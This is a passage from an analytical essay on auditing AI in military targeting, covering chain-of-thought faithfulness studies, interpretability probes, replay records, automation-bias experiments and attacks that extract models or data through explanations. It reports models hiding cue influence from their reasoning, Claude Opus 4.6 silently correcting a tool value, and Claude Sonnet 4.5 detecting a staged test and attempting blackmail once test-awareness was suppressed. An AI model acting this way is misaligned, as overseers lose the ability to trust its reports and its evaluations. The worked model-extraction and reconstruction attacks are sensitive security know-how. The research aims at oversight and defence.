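These percentages also depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in 2025 and 74.8% in Young's test. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, his criterion was broader and the model may have been updated. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) then applied three methods to the same 10,276 chains. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful, the search backed by a panel of language models 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 as sole judge 69.7%. For the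 professor cue, the panel method gave 97.3% and the single judge 53.9%. The chains nearly always mentioned the professor, but the methods differed on whether a mention counted as admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. A supplier's faithfulness rate is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the supplier also explains how faithfulness was judged.

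The commander also usually reads only the answer, not the chain of thought. In Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which draws on the same experiment, 55.4% of cue-following cases had words related to the cue in the chain but none in the visible answer, and 11.8% had them in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its chains and in none of its 819 answers. The keywords are crude (they include "source" and "pattern"), so the exact figures are uncertain, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. An organisation that stores only the finished brief discards the chain, where an influence on the answer is most likely to show.

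A model in a targeting tool would receive much of its evidence through database searches and retrieved documents, but most cue tests put the cue in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two routes on 15 open-weight models. Their prompts concern contested questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each includes a sign of which side the user favours, given either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as an email thread, from which the model has to infer the preference. The same text appears either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

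Answers followed the preference roughly half the time in every condition. On all 15 models, the chain of thought recorded the decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue came through a tool than in a message, and less often when the cue was raw. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap on seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. The questions were matters of opinion, on which a model can please the user without getting a fact wrong, so its identification of a launcher might be harder to sway. Still, an assistant with access to staff email could let a commander's impatience influence its answer without recording this in its reasoning.

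*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) tested whether unfaithful reasoning is a sign of a wrong answer. It measured how much each step in a chain of reasoning depends on earlier steps that logically support it ($D_2$) and how much on the rest of the preceding text ($D_1$), and defined the unfaithful share as $D_1/(D_1+D_2)$. On mathematical and multi-step questions, a higher unfaithful share at the answer went with greater uncertainty in the model, but its relation to correctness was weak or inconsistent. So an auditor can't conclude that a target is wrong because the explanation is unfaithful, or that the explanation is faithful because the target is correct.

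### Inside the network

Developers themselves report that monitoring a model by its chain of thought has limits. Interpretability researchers instead study the network's internal activity to find what caused an answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together the paths produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is a valid method but not the one it had used.

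A model's stated reasons can differ from how it reached its answer even without a planted cue. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model that settles on an answer from surface features of the question, then writes reasoning whose individual steps are often sound. That reasoning may even mention the decisive premise without changing the answer.

A model seems more likely to rely on its written reasoning when a question is hard. For *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy recall questions, the probes could predict the answer far earlier in the chain of thought than a monitor reading the text could. On hard graduate-level science questions, the reasoning looked genuine, and backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large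 change. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports probes that detect cue-driven rationalisation before the model has written any chain of thought. If these results carry over to military models, written reasoning deserves less weight for a quick recognition than for a route calculation.

A probe finds only what a researcher trained it to find. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published a broader method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns the activity at an intermediate layer of the network into a ranked list of words which that activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ the researchers compute

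$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers that layer $\ell$ holds at position $t$ in the text. The derivative measures how a small change to these numbers would alter the final layer at that position or any later one, $t'$. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts. To get the list of words, they multiply a layer's activity by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's ordinary output step.

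The researchers checked that these internal patterns affect the model's answers. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

Some of the audit cases resemble what a military investigator would look for. In one, a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 a wrong value, and the model substituted the correct one without disclosing it. The lens showed "hiding" at the tool call and "secret" just after the wrong value appeared. Military investigators would want to know if software had corrected a sensor reading without reporting it. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to blackmail an executive in all 180 runs of a staged scenario, and usually wrote that the scenario was a test. After the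 researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model can tell that it is being tested.

The lens has limits, most of which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only concepts that have a single-token name in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how they relate, so a readout containing "civilian" and "absent" wouldn't show what was absent or from where. Some readouts make no sense. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) puts the activity that the lens captures at less than a tenth of the total, and routine processing largely bypasses that activity. Auditors therefore have reason to investigate when a suspicious word appears in a readout, but they can't rule out a problem when no such word appears.

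All this work needs access that an ordinary user lacks. Building the lens requires the model's weights, because it involves calculating backwards through the network's layers, and using it requires reading the model's internal activity as it runs. Anthropic can do this with Claude, and anyone with enough computing power can do it with an open-weight model. Anthropic has released its code, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. A unit that uses a proprietary model through the supplier's interface gets only text. To examine a classified brief, either the supplier's engineers must see the prompt or the government's engineers must have the weights. Whichever engineers do the work must also be able to give the model exactly the input it originally received.

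### Running the prompt again

An investigator who types the same request into the same tool a month later may get a different brief, even if nobody has done anything wrong. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the probabilities for the word before "a launcher" are 0.6 for "probably", 0.3 for "possibly" and 0.1 for "certainly", the commander will read something other than "probably" in four runs out of ten, on average. Operators can make the most likely word even more likely by lowering a setting called temperature. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At zero the software always picks the most likely word, but tiny rounding differences between runs can still change which word that is when two are nearly tied, and one changed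 word can alter everything after it.

The model may have changed too. Young reached DeepSeek-R1 through a commercial service and couldn't rule out an update since the 2025 test. Maven's users moved off Claude during 2026, so an inquiry into a brief from that spring might first have to find a copy of the model that wrote it. The material given to the model also changes. An analyst may have amended an intelligence report since the strike, or added a damage assessment that mentions a family. A tool call for the latest image of the yard would now return one taken after the strike, showing a crater.

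A replay record stores the inputs, model version, settings and human actions needed to reconstruct how an output was produced and used. Young's experiment used a simple one, with the model's name, the question, the cue, the chain of thought, the answer and the time of each run, but a targeting brief needs a more detailed record.

| Stored field | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with the weights kept by someone | Which model wrote the text, and whether a rerun uses the same one |
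| Standing instructions, the user's prompt and the earlier conversation | Whether the request steered the answer, for instance by calling the site a launcher |
| Retrieved documents, in the version retrieved | What evidence the model received, how old it was and what the brief left out |
| Tool calls and exactly what they returned | Whether an error began in a sensor or database, or in the model |
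| Temperature, random seed and software version | Whether the wording was typical of the model or a rare draw |
| Chain of thought, if there is one | Whether it mentions influences that the brief omits |
| Every draft, including rejected ones | Whether staff regenerated the brief until they liked it |
| The screen as the user saw it | Which scores and warnings the user could have known about |
| Edits and approvals, with names and times | Who changed or approved the text, and how long they had it |

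With such a record, an auditor can rerun the brief many times and count how often a phrase appears. If "no sign of civilian use" appears in 97 of 100 reruns, the model was disposed to write it, but if it appears in only 4, the commander received an unusual output. The auditor can also remove one intercepted call from the inputs and run the brief another hundred times. If "probably a launcher" still appears as often, the call wasn't necessary to the judgement, whatever reasons the model gave. This is the cue test in reverse, applied to the case being audited, and it requires a working copy of the model but no access to the network's internal activity. Because the record would contain the intercepts themselves, it would need at least as much protection as they have, including protection against alteration.

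### Checking the claims instead

Some of these difficulties matter less if people treat a rationale as a list of claims to check. Suppose the rationale for the yard cites drone images from two dates that show no civilian vehicles, and an intercepted call that places a missile crew at the compound. If an analyst checks the images and the call and finds that they support the claims, the commander has grounds for the judgement however the model arrived at it. The steering experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* are mildly encouraging. When a model was pushed towards a wrong answer, its reasoning either asserted false premises or drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A reader with the sources and enough time could catch both kinds of error.

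Wood argues that trust doesn't require transparency. People trust colleagues whose minds they can't inspect, and an opaque system can earn trust in its capability and reliability by working as intended across a wide range of tests. That seems right for a detector whose errors a tester can count, but it helps less with a generated judgement about a compound, because nobody may ever record the outcome.

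Someone other than the model should check its work. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four language models responded to how methodical a source sounded and hardly at all to whether its numbers were possible. Letting the models reason first didn't correct this. A second model checking the first might accept the same impossible figure.

Checking the cited sources also doesn't reveal what the rationale leaves out. Every statement about the yard could be true even if the model ignored a thermal image, taken between the two cited dates, of people asleep in the outbuilding. "No sign of civilian use" is a claim about everything anyone observed, so to check it an analyst has to go through material the brief doesn't mention, and avoiding that work was much of the reason for having software write the brief.

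Even when a detector's answer is correct, how it reached that answer matters for later cases. If it flagged a vehicle in a yard because of tyre tracks, and an analyst confirms from other sources that the vehicle was a launcher, the analyst has properly checked that one strike. But the detector will keep flagging tracks, and an enemy who works this out can trigger false detections by driving a lorry round an empty yard.

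## How closely military users examine machine recommendations

When armed forces answer doubts about their software, they tend to point to the person who can catch a false detection before a strike. In the Israeli military, according to the law journal JUSTICE, only a commander can make the final decision to use force, with or without AI. Critics reply that a person who approves whatever appears on the screen is no safeguard. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the idea that such software merely augments human decisions. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

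Critics fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer might approve a wrong target because the software proposed it, or overlook a launcher because the software gave no alert. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it came from a machine. This can also kill people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgement.

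### Why people might check less

The officer who reads the brief about the walled yard has 211 other candidates to review. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that human judgement risks becoming a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

Fluent prose may also make people less vigilant. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations raised readers' confidence in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by He and colleagues in which 306 people judged loan applications with help from an AI system. Some could ask a language model to explain the system's predictions, while others had a static dashboard or a simpler, rule-based chatbot. The language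 model's plausible answers led people to trust the system even when its predictions were wrong.

People may also trust checks that they assume someone else has made. A commander may assume that the analyst looked at the photograph, while the analyst assumes that testers measured the detector's errors. A system's good record can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system is right 98% of the time, an officer who carefully checks 30 of its recommendations has a better than even chance of finding no errors, and may reasonably doubt that the checking was worthwhile.

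Sharing a decision with a machine could also make people feel less responsible for it. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this "moral buffering": an operator who can blame the software expects to feel less guilt if things go wrong, and so has less reason to take care. They also discuss the slower danger that soldiers who rarely make such decisions unaided will lose the skill.

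High stakes could just as easily make people warier of a machine. Research on civilians is mixed. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. If officers behave like those professionals, they will resist the software, but their decisions won't necessarily improve.

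### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system's interface and asked participants to decide whether to approve strikes, varying whether the intelligence came from the AI system or from human analysts. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. He found no evidence of automation bias.

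Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference, according to Shereshevsky. The paper's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the slightly more cautious claim that explanatory features reduced aversion and "promote more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. But the study compares one source of recommendations with another, so participants could have approved too many strikes from both.

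Kahn and colleagues ran a simpler test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and used the wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with respondents to an identical 2022 survey of the public in nine countries, using only the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

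The analysis of automation bias used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. About half of those rounds had correct advice, so these rates understate how often people followed wrong advice. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

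The cadets did better, but the comparison slightly overstates their advantage. They had answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, while the public had answered 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores corrects for some of this, but a 2022 sample of young people from nine countries is still not a matched civilian comparison group for West Point cadets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study also can't show whether training made the difference.

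The study also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The reported rate of aversion is probably much too high. The cadets had 516 easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The study counts 229 rounds as rejections of correct advice. But given the cadets' practice scores, most of them had probably already chosen the right answer in those rounds, so they were agreeing with the AI when they kept their answer.

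In Australia, Dobos and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in control of a simulated remote weapon in 2024. Each trainee watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and could click a mouse to shoot. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of a commercial vision system, some correct and some wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees made the right decision. One likely reason is that the researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong.

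*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which operators feel confident in what they see. The trainees' confidence wasn't always justified. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the statistical model is an ordinary logit, its coefficients for the sharper footage imply that trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label could have reduced these errors, but it made no detectable difference.

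### Approving more and judging better

An explanation may make people trust a system more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose that without an explanation, officers approve 60% of correct recommendations and 30% of wrong ones. With an explanation, they approve 75% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations approved | 36 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
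| Wrong recommendations approved | 12 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Total approved | 48 | 63 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 25% | 29% |
| Right decisions, including rejections | 64 | 67 |

The officers are now more willing to approve anything. The gap between the two approval rates is still 30 points, so they separate correct recommendations from wrong ones about as well as before. Psychologists measure this ability with a statistic called d-prime:

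$$d' = z(\text{approval rate if correct}) - z(\text{approval rate if wrong})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and a $d'$ of zero would mean the officers couldn't tell the difference at all. The $d'$ is 0.78 without the explanation and 0.80 with it.

The number of right decisions in every hundred rises from 64 to 67 only because most of the recommendations were correct. If half had been wrong, it would have stayed at 65. Counting decisions this way also gives equal weight to a missed launcher and a bombed house. In this example the explanation produces nine more valid strikes and six more wrongful ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on what was in the six buildings wrongly struck.

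To detect whether an explanation increases wrongful approvals, researchers would have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and report approval of correct and wrong ones separately. *Black Box Warfare* mainly reports a difference in approval between sources. If an explanation raised approval of the AI's targets from 48% to 63%, aversion would shrink, as the abstract describes, even if wrongful approvals rose by half. More thoughtful evaluation is encouraging, but people can still approve a wrong target after thinking carefully.

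The sample was big enough to reveal a 15-point change in approval. With 500 people in each of two groups, such a change would be nearly five times its standard error. A change in judgement is harder to measure. Researchers could divide 2,000 people into four equal groups, with correct or wrong recommendations and with or without explanations, and record one decision from each person. Even then, their estimate of any change in the 30-point gap would have a margin of error of about eight points, so they could miss a modest but useful improvement.

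The West Point experiment included wrong advice but tested no explanations. The closest it came was telling cadets whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of properly calibrated trust. This response would be sensible outside the experiment, since a tested system usually deserves more trust. But the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other, so the result also shows how an assurance about earlier checks can make people more willing to follow advice, including bad advice.

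The Australian study separated correct labels from wrong ones, but it was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In the sharper footage of the rifle and camera clips, the coefficient comparing correct with incorrect labels was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. The true value could therefore be as high as 0.41, roughly enough to raise the share of right decisions from 50% to almost 70%. That range easily includes a shift like the one in the worked example, from 30% to 45%. Dobos and colleagues are right that they detected no effect, but a sample of 81 people is too small to support their claim that the labels had "no real impact".

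### Approvals in 20 seconds

Reports from Gaza describe operators approving machine recommendations with little scrutiny, which is very unlike algorithm aversion. Israel's Lavender system gave each Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine that Responsible Statecraft summarised in 2024. A later opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, citing the magazine, says approval amounted to a few seconds of rubber-stamping. A passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quotes under Schneier's post mentions reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

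The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approval within seconds were probably incorrect. Relying on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they suggest that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

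The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A rule that analysts must examine a target doesn't show how long they spent on it. And if commanders had accepted a certain error rate and wanted targets quickly, an officer who approved one in 20 seconds might have been following policy without particularly trusting the machine. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction when they warn that standard procedures could call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. An experiment on individual judgement wouldn't detect that kind of failure, because the fault would lie in the procedures.

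Simple arithmetic shows how much time a given pace allows. If $R$ reviewers each work $H$ hours on $N$ targets, and $k$ people have to check each target, every check can last

$$t = \frac{60 \times R \times H}{N \times k}\ \text{minutes}$$

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, according to the Washington Post (quoted in Georgia Tech, 2026). The average over the first 38 days was about 340 a day. The reviewer numbers and hours below are assumptions, though the figure of 20 reviewers matches the size of the Maven targeting team that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco described.

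| Targets in a day | Reviewers | Hours each | People checking each target | Minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 12 | 1 | 36 |
| 340 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 42 |

How closely people examined the targets can't be judged from the number of strikes alone. With 84 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, each target in a day of 1,000 strikes could get an hour of review, although the opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft asserts that people can't verify that many. Planners may also have prepared many of the first day's targets months earlier, which would make the table far too pessimistic. But reviewers also spend time on candidates that they reject. If they looked at three for every one struck, 14 minutes for each would become less than five.

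The 20 seconds reportedly spent checking each name from Lavender look more like a choice than a necessity. At that speed, one person could clear 37,000 names in 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, 20 people working 12-hour shifts would need 26 days. That is slow for a war but feasible, since an army could assign more people.

Shereshevsky worries about pace even when every target is lawful. He imagines a traditional process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If the same number of staff had previously spent 40 hours on each target, they would now have 13 minutes. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't attack them all. He and Yuval Shany call this restraint a principle of that law and argue that faster target production could erode it. A reviewer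 with 13 minutes might confirm that a vehicle in a yard is a launcher, but would have little time to consider whether destroying it is worth the harm to the neighbours.

### Why a survey may differ from a war

The cadets made ten judgements in a survey that took about 12 minutes. An operator in a long campaign might make hundreds, and could learn over time that the system is usually right and that nobody asks about the cases where it is wrong. The reader who quoted the Lavender passage suggests that participants in an experiment may behave differently because researchers are watching them. They also have no superior waiting for the day's list. They may be calmer than operators at war, where vengeful feelings are stronger and more common. According to another reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare*, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

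Wartime practice is not necessarily less careful than an experiment, however. A West Point cadet who clicked carelessly risked nothing, and received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course for taking part, whereas an officer who approves a real strike may have to live with the deaths or answer for them in court. Real operators also know how their systems tend to behave, which someone using a replica for the first time can't.

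None of these studies has measured scrutiny directly. They counted approvals, changed answers and shots, but an officer can approve a target after an hour with the sources or after a glance at the score. To measure scrutiny, researchers would need to know what the officer opened, for how long, and whether anything in it could have changed the decision. The West Point experiment also left out errors of omission, because participants could revise their answers only if they received advice. It would not have detected bias in an officer who never looks beyond the software's list.

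Twenty seconds is very little time to consider killing someone, but the press reports do not show that AI outputs get less scrutiny than human ones. They do not include how long the same officers spent on targets that human analysts had nominated under the same pressure. The officers may have approved those in 20 seconds too. The military experiments give weak support to the claim that people defer to AI because it is AI. The claim that high volume leaves too little time for checking depends on staffing figures that armed forces rarely publish.

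### Explanations that argue against the recommendation

Developers often have a language model turn the scores from LIME or SHAP into a readable story that supports the output. Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory want the model to play devil's advocate instead, by pointing out where the explanation is unreliable, offering rival interpretations and describing small changes that would reverse the result. For the yard, it might write that the tyre tracks account for more of the detector's score than the vehicle does, that an ordinary lorry could have made them, and that nobody has checked the outbuilding for people.

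The proposal comes from a position paper that offers sample prompts but doesn't test them. The paper cites modestly encouraging evidence. Chiang and colleagues gave groups a language model that argued against an AI's recommendations, and participants found it a useful collaborator. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that force people to think before they accept an AI's answer. Users made more correct decisions when the AI was wrong, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An army can order its staff to use a tool they dislike, but it can't easily make them read the tool's objections.

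An ordinary explanation can make officers more likely to approve correct and wrong recommendations alike, and a devil's advocate can make them less likely to approve either. If it lowered the approval rates in the worked example from 75% for correct recommendations and 45% for wrong ones back to 60% and 30%, it would prevent six wrongful strikes but also nine valid ones, and the officers would be no better at telling them apart. If the rates fell to 70% and 25% instead, officers would approve 42 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, which would be an improvement in judgement. A fair test would have to include both correct and wrong recommendations, because a fluent model can produce plausible objections to either.

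The usefulness of objections probably depends largely on how specific they are. If every brief ends with a warning that sensors can err and sources can mislead, officers will soon stop reading the warning. An objection such as "No image covers the outbuilding after 14 June" gives them something to check, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. But a devil's advocate that receives only the documents behind the original brief can't point to a thermal image, missing from those documents, that shows people asleep in the outbuilding. An analyst with seven minutes per target may not have time to look for it.

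## What an adversary could learn from an explanation

An objection such as "No image covers the outbuilding after 14 June" gives an analyst something to check, but a missile crew in the yard could also learn from it when drone surveillance stopped. Armed forces practise operational secrecy, withholding information that an adversary could use, and they apply it to explanations as well as to plans and weapons. Marijan (2025) writes in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that states usually want their own operators to understand a system but hesitate to let outsiders evaluate it, partly because openness might show an attacker how to poison the system's data or interfere with its operation. Miklai, in *Black Box paradox*, considers full transparency undesirable even when technically feasible, because a model's rationales could reveal strategy and exploitable weaknesses.

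Miklai gives no evidence for this fear. Most of the available evidence comes from computer-security research on civilian systems, and it is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

### The model

An enemy with a working copy of a targeting model could run photographs of its own sites through it to see which ones the model flags, as often as it liked and at no risk. It could get a copy by stealing the model file or by model extraction, in which an attacker sends inputs to a model, records the outputs and uses them to build an imitation.

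The textbook case is a score that adds up weighted features:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Suppose a tool ranks sites by three features: whether a launcher is present, how many intercepted calls mention the site, and how many hours have passed since the last sighting. The weights are 40, 25 and −2, and the tool adds a constant $b$ of 10 to every score. An attacker who sees only the scores must find four unknowns, which takes four queries.

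| Site submitted | Score | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|
| No launcher, no calls, seen just now | 10 | $b = 10$ |
| The same, with a launcher | 50 | $w_1 = 50 - 10 = 40$ |
| The same as the first, with one call | 35 | $w_2 = 35 - 10 = 25$ |
| The same as the first, seen an hour ago | 8 | $w_3 = 8 - 10 = -2$ |

A gradient explanation shows how much the score would change with a small change in each feature. For this tool it is (40, 25, −2) for every site, because those are the weights. An attacker can therefore learn $w$ from one explained site and calculate $b$ from its score. If a site with a launcher, one call and a six-hour-old sighting scores 63, then $b$ is 63 − (40 + 25 − 12), or 10. With 10,000 features, the attacker would need 10,001 scores without explanations, but still only one with an explanation.

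*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts from this case, without the $b$, and extends it to a neural network with one hidden layer. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and behaves like a linear score inside each, so the gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the border. The algorithm searches along a line for these jumps. The difference between the gradients on either side of a jump gives the weights of one hidden unit, apart from the sign, and a second round of queries determines the signs. For $h$ hidden units and $d$ features, the number of queries grows roughly as $h \log h$, whereas an attacker who sees only outputs needs on the order of $d \times h$.

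They also attacked image classifiers. Copying the simplest, which read handwritten digits, took one query with a gradient and 784 without, one for each pixel. A small convolutional network took 10 queries instead of 1,000 on digits, and 100 instead of 10,000 on colour photographs. For the two largest networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, gave practically no protection. The attack also worked with random noise in place of real images. After 10 gradient queries of noise, the copy of the digit network was 84% accurate, while 10,000 queries without gradients produced a copy that was 71% accurate. An enemy who lacked the army's photographs could therefore still make progress towards copying its classifier.

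Later work has extended these attacks and shown their limits. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies that attack models through their explanations. One attack on a larger image classifier needed 2.5 million queries with explanations to match what had taken 20 million without them, which is one-eighth as many but still a large number. Another, Autolycus, uses LIME and SHAP. According to *Cutpurse* (2026), the attacker changes sample inputs along the features with the highest attribution and trains a copy on the model's answers. Autolycus needed only 100 queries to imitate a simple model of breast-cancer data, but pixel-level explanations of images did not help it. On this evidence, a formula that ranks targets is easier to copy through its explanations than a network that finds vehicles.

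### The training data

Training images show what an army's sensors have seen and how clearly. If an enemy discovers that a picture of a certain depot was in the training set, it learns that someone photographed the depot. Membership inference means trying to find out whether a model was trained on a given record. *DeepLeak* (2026) credits Shokri and colleagues with first showing that explanations can help with this.

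Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, relied on a side effect of training, which tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the examples it learns from. Near a training example, small changes to the input therefore barely affect the answer, and the gradient tends to be small and even. Their attack treats a record $x$ as a member of the training set if

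$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi(x)) \le \tau$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the explanation, the variance measures how unevenly it spreads influence across the features, and $\tau$ is a cut-off that the attacker can estimate by training similar models. The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170, but failed on photographs and on two datasets with few features.

Attacks on images have since improved. One that Oksuz and colleagues review correctly flagged between 2.2% and 3.7% of training images when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of outside images. Among 10,000 images of each kind, it would find 220 to 370 training images and raise about 10 false alarms, so an enemy could usually trust a hit but would miss nearly all the training images. Part of the improvement came from how the attack queried the model, which did not require explanations. The attacker must also already have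 the image being tested. Hospital records circulate among insurers and researchers, but an enemy seldom has copies of the other side's reconnaissance photographs, so this threat is probably smaller for a military detector than for a hospital's model.

Explanations that work by example are much more dangerous. Some tools justify an answer by showing the training records that influenced it most, so a military system trained on secret photographs would reveal some of them in its explanations. With such a tool, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the entire training set when the data had many features.

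### Sources and methods

Sources and methods, meaning how intelligence was obtained, are often more sensitive than the conclusion. A launcher's location is no longer secret once the launcher is destroyed. But if the enemy learns that a phone call gave the location away, it can change its phones or look for the person who talked, and the army loses the intelligence it would have gained from future calls.

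Even a table of numbers can expose them. For a linear score, SHAP usually compares each feature with its average $\bar{x}_i$:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Suppose the breakdown of the site that scored 63 includes the line "recency of sighting: +8". Anyone who knows that the weight is −2 and that sightings are ten hours old on average can solve 8 = −2(x − 10) and find that the last sighting was six hours old. An enemy who knows this may be able to work out which aircraft or satellite was overhead. Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values allow this kind of exact reconstruction for linear models. Luo and colleagues reconstructed inputs less precisely in attacks on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They used their own queries to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then recovered another customer's inputs from that customer's report.

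A language model may name its source when it explains a judgement. The supplier can train the model to keep secrets out of its answers, but the chain of thought is harder to control. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented personal profiles and told them to write placeholders such as "<name>" in their reasoning instead of the real details. Most of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their chains or fewer. They used at least one real detail in 19% to 78%. When the researchers forced three of the models to reason for six times as long, the answers revealed less personal information but the reasoning revealed more.

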